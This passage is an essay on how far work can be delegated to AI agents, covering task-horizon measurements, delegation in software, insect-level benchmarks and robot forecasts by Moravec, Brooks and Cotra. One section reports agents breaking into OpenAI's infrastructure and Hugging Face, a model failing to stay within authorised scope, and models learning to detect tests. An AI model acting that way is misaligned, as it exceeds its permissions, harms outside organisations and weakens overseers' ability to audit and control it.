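A 50% success rate is also too low for work that nobody checks. On METR's older tasks, Mythos Preview's horizon was about four hours at 80% success. Combined with 16 hours at 50%, this gives a *β* of 1, and the same curve reaches 99% success only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more short tasks to measure one, so the ten-minute figure only illustrates how much shorter tasks have to be before people can delegate them without checking the results.

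### Real tasks are harder

Agents do much worse on the work that companies actually give them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam used internal figures from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. His estimates were about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, even after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. The task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

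Part of this gap comes from how METR counts time. The people it hires are new to each task, and an expert who knows the project might finish up to ten times faster. A task that METR counts as three hours might be a 20-minute job for someone inside the company. Even after correcting for a full factor of ten, real tasks would still look three or four times harder than METR's. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points to some likely reasons: METR's original tasks all had automatic scoring, none involved other agents, and very few penalized mistakes. Ordinary work often involves colleagues, and some mistakes are expensive.

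Freelance work is a more independent test, because clients have already paid people to do it. The Remote Labor Index, introduced by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI in October 2025, uses 240 completed projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept an agent's version, and the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. Developers have since replaced those agents, so the result is more useful as a baseline than as a guide to current ability, but it shows how much worse agents were at general office work than at coding a year ago.

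### Why software suits delegation

A programmer can often check code by running tests, which takes less time than writing it. If the code is bad, the team can restore the previous version. A second attempt takes some computing and breaks nothing, whereas a robot that drops a glass can't try again with the same glass.

In one case from Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors in the company's software by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The company could check the quality of the fixes by counting the errors before and after.

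Easy checking also helps developers train the agents. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works best when a computer can tell success from failure. Delegation has therefore advanced fastest in work that is easy to check, where it was already least risky. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on harder-to-verify tasks as it has in programming and mathematics.

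Repeated attempts help less when an agent fails some tasks every time. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks near its horizon, always failed at another third, and got mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its overall success rate is 50%. Three attempts at each task would raise that to 62.5%, compared with 87.5% if every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success. More attempts could raise it to at most about 67%.

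Checks also miss mistakes. Anthropic found that an automatic review by Claude would have caught only roughly a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. OpenAI's researchers often have to supervise agents closely because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck as agents write more. In terms of the cost condition, an agent makes the work itself cheap, but supervising it can cost as much as before.

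### Are these agents below animal level?

People already delegate large amounts of work to software agents, even though these agents fall well short of insect-level ability in the full sense because they have no body and don't find their own energy. Ranking them below an ant would be odd, since they do abstract work that no animal can do, much as Moravec's paradox would suggest. A more useful comparison would cover only the insect abilities that don't require a body, such as learning unfamiliar surroundings and operating for weeks.

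ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures the first of these. It puts an agent into a simple game without instructions, and the agent has to find out by acting what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve every game. When the test came out in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on the same day, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

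- It scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard set-up, which is the same for every company's model and so allows a fair comparison.
- It scored 99.9% with a set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view as the game goes on.

The model was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the software around it. The lower score is better for comparing companies' models, but the higher one would matter more to an employer, who gets the model and its software together. Either way, it is no longer safe to say that these systems can't learn a new environment by exploring it. But the games are small and tidy, and a wrong move does no lasting harm.

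Agents have had more trouble with work that continues for weeks. In spring 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text, while people filled the shelves. The shop lost money. Customers talked Claude into discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and for a time it told people to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also once promised to deliver goods in person, which it could not do.

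Andon Labs also built a simulated version, Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a vending machine for what would be months of real time. In the first results, from early 2025, the best model earned more on average than the one person who tried it. But every model failed in some runs, often after it misread a delivery date and based later decisions on the mistake. The agents tended to drift further from the job after such errors, whereas an ant that misses its nest starts a systematic search.

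Newer agents have worked longer on a problem with a clear score. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of them the open question of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in around a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Because the agents worked in parallel, the 800 hours don't show that any one of them could run for a month.

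### When agents exceed their instructions

Stronger agents can do damage outside their task when they go wrong, whereas weak ones usually just waste an attempt. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and that month its agents also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models had also breached outside organisations during tests. Software is easy to delegate because people can undo mistakes by restoring an earlier version of the code, but that doesn't undo a break-in at another company.

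OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it moved its Astra model to more secure systems because of the model's possible hacking ability. Within a week, the computing used for Astra-class models, the most capable, fell by 59% in the training work OpenAI analysed, but other models used about 85% of the freed computing.

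Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved the planned release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September, after it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Zvi notes in *AI #196* that the company has since released newer models, including Astra 6.2.

Greater ability therefore changes what supervisors have to do. Over the past year, Anthropic's staff have had to correct or take over from Claude less and less often. But someone also has to make sure that an agent stays within its permissions, and a more capable agent has more ways to get around them. At OpenAI, researchers' recorded time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and it grew faster after the Hugging Face break-in. Much of that time went to research, so the figure doesn't measure the work of watching agents. A firm that looked only at falling intervention rates would still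 overlook that work.

Supervision may also get harder. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to get better at detecting when they are being tested and current methods of auditing their behaviour to become less reliable. He has proposed that developers agree to limit their models' capabilities until monitoring catches up, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

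## Forecasts of animal-level machines and how they have fared

Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks both predicted when robots would have the abilities of particular animals. Some of Moravec's dates passed years ago and the first of Brooks's are arriving now, so their forecasts can be checked. Other forecasters have used animal brains to estimate when AI will match people. That is a different question, but it depends on some of the same assumptions.

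### Converting brains into computing power

Moravec's forecasts rest on his estimate that a computer needs 1,000 MIPS to match the retina. In 2008 Moravec scaled this up by weight, comparing a brain of 1,500 grams with the 0.02 grams of image-processing circuitry in the retina:

1,000 MIPS × (1,500 g / 0.02 g) = 75 million MIPS

He rounded this to 100 million MIPS.

The same rule works for a honeybee. Her brain takes up about one cubic millimetre, and nervous tissue is about as dense as water, so it weighs roughly a thousandth of a gram:

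1,000 MIPS × (0.001 g / 0.02 g) = 50 MIPS

Moravec's other rule, a thousandth of a MIPS per neuron, gives 960 MIPS for a bee with 960,000 neurons. The two rules' results differ by a factor of about 20, largely because a bee's brain has many more neurons per gram than a human brain.

Comparing a bee with a current robot requires converting units. MIPS are millions of computer instructions per second, where an instruction might add two ten-digit numbers. AI chip makers use floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where each operation is a single arithmetic step on numbers with decimal places. If one instruction equals one operation, 100 million MIPS is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. This conversion is rough, but the estimates of brains' computing power are rougher. Joseph Carlsmith's later estimate for the human brain runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*,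 a review of forecasts based on brains.

In 2008, Moravec's company Seegrid sold warehouse robots with about 5,000 MIPS, which by the weight rule matched the computing power of 100 bees. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 runs on an H100 chip, which Erdil puts in the same range as a human brain. By that estimate, the chip would match more than a million bees by brain weight, or about 100,000 by neuron count.

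Moravec's estimate for the human brain wasn't always so high. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how it grew a hundredfold:

| When | Method | Operations per second | When the hardware would be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Counting switching operations in the brain | 1 trillion | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | The same | 1 trillion | In about 20 years, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories made |
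| Mid-1980s | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10 trillion | 2020 or 2030, in a $10,000 computer |
| 1990s | Retina, scaled up by volume | 100 trillion | About 2030, in a $1,000 computer |

The first two dates depended on money that nobody provided. Since the mid-1980s the date has hardly moved, because computing got cheaper faster than Moravec had expected, which made up for the higher target.

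Moravec's hardware forecast has done well. In 2020, AI researchers could buy about 10¹⁷ operations for a dollar, according to Astral Codex Ten. At his estimate of 100 trillion operations per second for a human brain, a dollar bought about 17 minutes of brain-equivalent computing, which works out to $3.60 an hour. A dollar would have bought more than three years of a bee's computing power, even at 960 MIPS.

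### A timetable from lizard to human

In 1991 Moravec predicted four generations of "universal robots", general-purpose machines that could run programs for many different jobs. When he described them again in 2008, he gave them more computing power and included fewer dates.

| Generation | Computing power (2008) | How it works | Date given in 1991 | Date given in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard-like | 20,000 MIPS | Follows a fixed program for each chore | 2000–2010 | 2010 |
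| Mouse-like | 100,000 MIPS | Learns from rewards and penalties | 2010–2020 | None |
| Monkey-like | 5 million MIPS | Rehearses tasks in a simulation | 2020–2030 | None |
| Human-like | 100 million MIPS | Reasons and generalises | 2030–2040 | 2040 |

Moravec explained his four generations of robots with the example of a robot that bangs its elbow while making beef Stroganoff. The first generation keeps banging it until the owner finds the robot another place to work or the software maker fixes the program. The second treats each bang as a penalty and gradually learns to use its other hand. The third makes its mistakes in a simulated kitchen first. The fourth adds a reasoning program, which can use the simulation's tidy description of the kitchen instead of raw camera images.

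In 1991 he thought the first generation would need only 1,000 MIPS. By 2008 he had raised his estimate to 20,000 MIPS, and he expected robots that would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish "perhaps by 2010". But Seegrid had sold only its first dozen robots by late 2007, and those just pulled loads along routes that a person had shown them.

No lizard-like universal robot arrived by 2010. Single-purpose machines vacuum floors, but at the start of 2026 Brooks had still not seen a robot carry a delivery the last ten yards, from the street to inside the front door. The best generalist robot policies can attempt many chores, but they fail too often to make a robot as dependable as the one Moravec described.

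Moravec also seems to have been wrong to assume that robots would master simple chores before they acquired more advanced abilities. π0.7 generates pictures of its next step, which are a limited version of the simulations he expected from the monkey-like generation, but it lacks the reliability he expected from the earlier lizard-like one.

A comparison Moravec made in 1998 fits better. He likened computing power to a flood rising over a landscape of human skills, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within another half century, or by about 2048. On this view, a robot that could put things away in an unfamiliar kitchen would come well after machines that could do mathematics.

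### Is computing power enough?

Moravec's own test for whether computing power is enough was whether robots still lacked some of an animal's skills after their computers had matched its brain. According to Moravec, AI programs typically ran on 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 MIPS in 1998, with power doubling every year, so the computers running them passed his estimate for a bee's brain between about 1995 and 1999, depending on which rule one uses. Shor's much higher estimate, about 13,000 MIPS, only delays the date to around 2008, when home computers had about 10,000 MIPS. But no robot yet combines the abilities on the insect checklist.

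By his own test, the assumption that computing power is enough has failed for insects. Forecasters therefore can't work out when a machine will behave like an animal just from the date when its computer is fast enough. The failure doesn't mean that brains have some ability computers can never have, since engineers have reproduced several of a bee's skills separately and the missing ones don't look impossible to program.

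Moravec's defenders can argue that everything else lagged behind the hardware, and he made one version of this argument himself. Between 1960 and 1990, general computing power grew a hundred thousandfold, but the computers available to each AI project stayed at about 1 MIPS because the gains went into giving more researchers cheaper machines rather than faster ones. Laboratories that had begun with some of the world's largest computers used million-dollar machines in the 1970s and $10,000 workstations by the mid-1980s.

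Progress picked up when the freeze ended. In October 1995 an experimental vehicle called Navlab V crossed the United States, driving itself more than 95% of the time with a 25-MIPS laptop. The freeze is therefore a good explanation for the poor robots of the 1980s but a weak one for those of 2026, because researchers have now had insect-level computing for about as long as the freeze lasted.

Training is a better excuse for the forecasts' errors. Moravec realised in 1998 that computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robot's own, would do the learning, and that makers would copy the results into each robot. So a robot's computer may be fast enough to run a skill long before anybody can afford to train it.

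Karnofsky notes in *Forecasting transformative AI* that training an AI takes not only computing but also a way to give it a huge number of tries at the task. A single robot would need less than 12 days for a million tries at a one-second task, but 114 years for a million tries at a one-hour task. Companies can shorten this by using simulations, recordings of people or many robots at once, but each has drawbacks, and simulations leave out some of what happens when a robot touches things.

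The evidence that robots' bodies hold them back is mixed. In 2008 Moravec thought that arms good enough for manual work already existed and that only the brain was missing. Brooks wrote in 2018 that widely used robot hands had not improved in 40 years, and has since noted real progress only in suction grippers. The RoboDojo trials support Moravec, because human operators succeeded using the same arms that the policies controlled. Brooks has the better case on lifting an elderly person out of bed, which he says no current robot can do safely and comfortably because none can sense and control forces well enough.

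Brooks distinguishes a "situated" robot, which responds to what is around it, from an "embodied" one, whose actions have physical effects that it senses at once. A talking robot face can be situated without being embodied in any physical interaction. He thinks current training methods treat robots like video game characters and ignore their weight and momentum or try to cancel them out. If he is right, adding computing power to the same methods won't help much.

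These excuses are plausible, but together they make Moravec's forecast hard to refute. He set no limit on how long software and training could lag behind the hardware, so someone could still defend the forecast in 2050 by saying that the programs aren't ready yet.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra tried to include the cost of training. In a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI risk, she estimated when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. The main version of her biological anchors method goes like this:

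1. Start with the human brain, at about 10¹⁵ operations per second.
2. Multiply by ten, to allow for AI being less efficient than a brain.
3. Use results from earlier AI models to estimate how much computing it would take to train a model of that size. Epoch AI gives her central estimates as between about 10³² and 10³⁷ operations, depending on how long the model must wait to find out whether it did well.
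4. Estimate how fast algorithms improve, computing gets cheaper and budgets grow, and find the year in which someone could pay for the training.

Her median was about 2052, with a 10% chance by 2031 and 78% by 2100.

Animal brains provide a scale for the size of AI models. By Cotra's estimates, large models before 2020 were about the size of a honeybee's brain, while GPT-3, the largest well-known language model of 2020, was a little smaller than a mouse's. GPT-3 could write essays but couldn't find food like a mouse, so its size on this scale was a poor guide to what it could do.

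Cotra also used animals to estimate how efficient AI is compared with nature. She judged that a program that played the video game StarCraft used about as much computing as a honeybee and seemed about equally impressive. Astral Codex Ten asked, "Impressive at what?" Because bees don't play StarCraft and the program couldn't find a flower, the choice of tasks can make either look better. This is a serious weakness in a comparison meant to give a numerical estimate of AI's efficiency.

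The third use is an upper limit based on evolution. If evolution had to carry out all the computing in all animals' nervous systems to produce a human brain, the total is

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁰ animals × 10⁵ operations per second = 10⁴¹ operations

The calculation for the anchor that depends most on animals treats every animal as a nematode, a tiny worm, because nematodes are so numerous that other animals hardly affect the total. It therefore has no separate figures for bees, mice or dogs. Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 10%.

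*Biological Anchors* also made fun of the whole approach by imagining a Victorian scientist who notices that the moon travels through space and predicts that people will too once they build ships as big as the moon. The same objection applies to Moravec's weight rule, because brain size may be convenient to measure without being what gives an animal its abilities.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing but badly underestimated progress in algorithms. She expected AI training to become about 30% more efficient each year, but it became about 200% more efficient. Together with smaller errors, this led her to forecast 3.6-fold annual growth in effective computing power, which combines the amount of computing with how efficiently developers use it. The actual growth was 10.7-fold a year. Over five years,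 that error compounds to a factor of about 230.

Cotra warned that she had spent the least time on this part, and she relied mainly on one paper that compared six image-recognition models. In 2025, John Crox put newer data into a successor to her model and got 2030 as the date for human-level AI. A 2022 review in *Astral Codex Ten* had changed several of her inputs to reflect the reviewer's doubts and got about 2065, which now looks less accurate than her original date.

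The new date can't be counted as a success yet, since 2030 hasn't arrived. It is also weak evidence about when robots will be able to do what animals do. Cotra treated computing as the main obstacle, and progress since 2020 has been fastest in software, where a program can make millions of attempts at little expense. If the main obstacle for robots is practice in the physical world, faster growth in computing will move their date up much less.

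Expert surveys have a similar problem. In one that Katja Grace and colleagues conducted before Cotra's report, the median answer of 352 AI experts was that AI would outperform humans at all tasks by 2062, though answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. An expert who expected superb software in 2030 and competent robots in 2062 would have given the same date as one who expected both in 2062, so we can't tell from the median when these experts expected animal-like dexterity.

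### Brooks's predictions

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published predictions with dates attached and promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. His latest review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, is from the summer of 2026.

| What Brooks predicted | No earlier than | His assessment in 2026 |
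|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home, including steps and clutter | 2026 | None so far |
| The same robot as an expensive product, then an affordable one | 2030, then 2035 | Both dates "in real danger" |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 (and, he hopes, by 2040) | Very slow progress on hands with fingers |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | 2028 | Already counted as correct |
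| Robots in use that carry a package from a vehicle into a house | 2028 | Already counted as correct |
| An AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | 2048 | Open |

Brooks thinks his predictions held up well overall and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. He counted his 2028 predictions on elderly care and deliveries as correct about 18 months early because he had seen no convincing demonstration of either job. Food delivery robots don't change his mind, since each delivery involves at least three people.

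Brooks's good record is partly due to how he phrased his predictions. "No earlier than 2028" is correct if the robot arrives in 2028, in 2060 or never. Such predictions can show that other people were too optimistic, but not that Brooks knows when the robot will come. He sometimes treats them as estimates of when it will arrive, and worries about his home-robot dates even though a late robot can't make them wrong.

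Predictions with a deadline are riskier. In 2018, Brooks predicted that a "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Large language models fitted that prediction, though he admits he had no idea what the next big thing would be and was lucky with the date. He also expected conversational agents with long-term memory to be in use by 2025, and now says he was too optimistic.

Brooks allows himself some "hemming and hawing", as he calls it, when a machine seems to do something much sooner than he predicted but people are helping it behind the scenes. In such cases, he says the promised technology hasn't really arrived. His main example is Waymo, which uses remote staff and gig workers.

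The allowance is reasonable for a prediction about machines working alone. But because almost every machine needs some help, it also lets Brooks discount one that arrives earlier than he predicted. A fairer rule would set the permitted amount of help in advance, for example one intervention per week.

He has also used the allowance to make one of his own predictions easier to disprove. He predicted that it would be 2028 or later before 50 of the 100 biggest US cities had driverless taxis, and he decided to count services with remote help, though not cars with a safety driver in a front seat. Waymo operated in five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong.

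The mouse prediction will be harder to settle because Brooks has not said how to test whether a system has reached "the level of a mouse". In 2018 he wrote that he would need a whole new blog post to explain the prediction. He uses "ongoing existence" to mean that no day repeats another, whereas every day was a repeat for all AI systems in 2018. In 2026 he described an agent that can distinguish what should be the same as yesterday from what has probably changed. That ability would be very useful in a machine that works for months, and it doesn't require a body.

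Whether the dog forecast has come true, by contrast, depends on who is judging, because a robot only has to *seem* as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog. An owner might grow fond of a robot that greets her at the door, while a farmer would want it to herd sheep. Brooks wrote that many people thought such robots already existed, and that they were wrong.

Brooks has commercial interests in these questions. A company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, so he knows unusually well how messy homes are. His current company, Robust AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots that he says work without remote operators. He therefore has a reason to emphasise how much help other companies' machines need.

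### What robot makers promise

Robot enthusiasts have usually predicted much earlier dates. According to Moravec, experts in the 1950s expected robots to be cleaning floors and mowing lawns within a decade or two. Machines now do both, but they arrived several decades later than predicted, and each is built for a single job.

Brooks cites a more recent promise by the chief executive of a humanoid robot company that its robots would be in 10% of US households by 2030. He objects that no technology has ever spread that fast, not even home computers, mobile phones or the internet.

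For comparison, launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew 38% a year for eight years, which he describes as very high for a complex technology. At that rate, the number of household robots would grow about 3.6-fold in the four years from the start of 2026. For 10% of households to own a humanoid robot by 2030, nearly 3% would have had to own one at the start of 2026. A consumer product can spread faster than a rocket, especially from a small base, but at that point makers were still showing robots that people controlled remotely.

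The promise is due in 2030, which is also Brooks's earliest date for a home robot that can handle steps and clutter. If humanoids reach that many homes but remote operators do much of the work, the makers could say they had kept their promise, though Brooks could still object that robots able to do the work on their own hadn't arrived.
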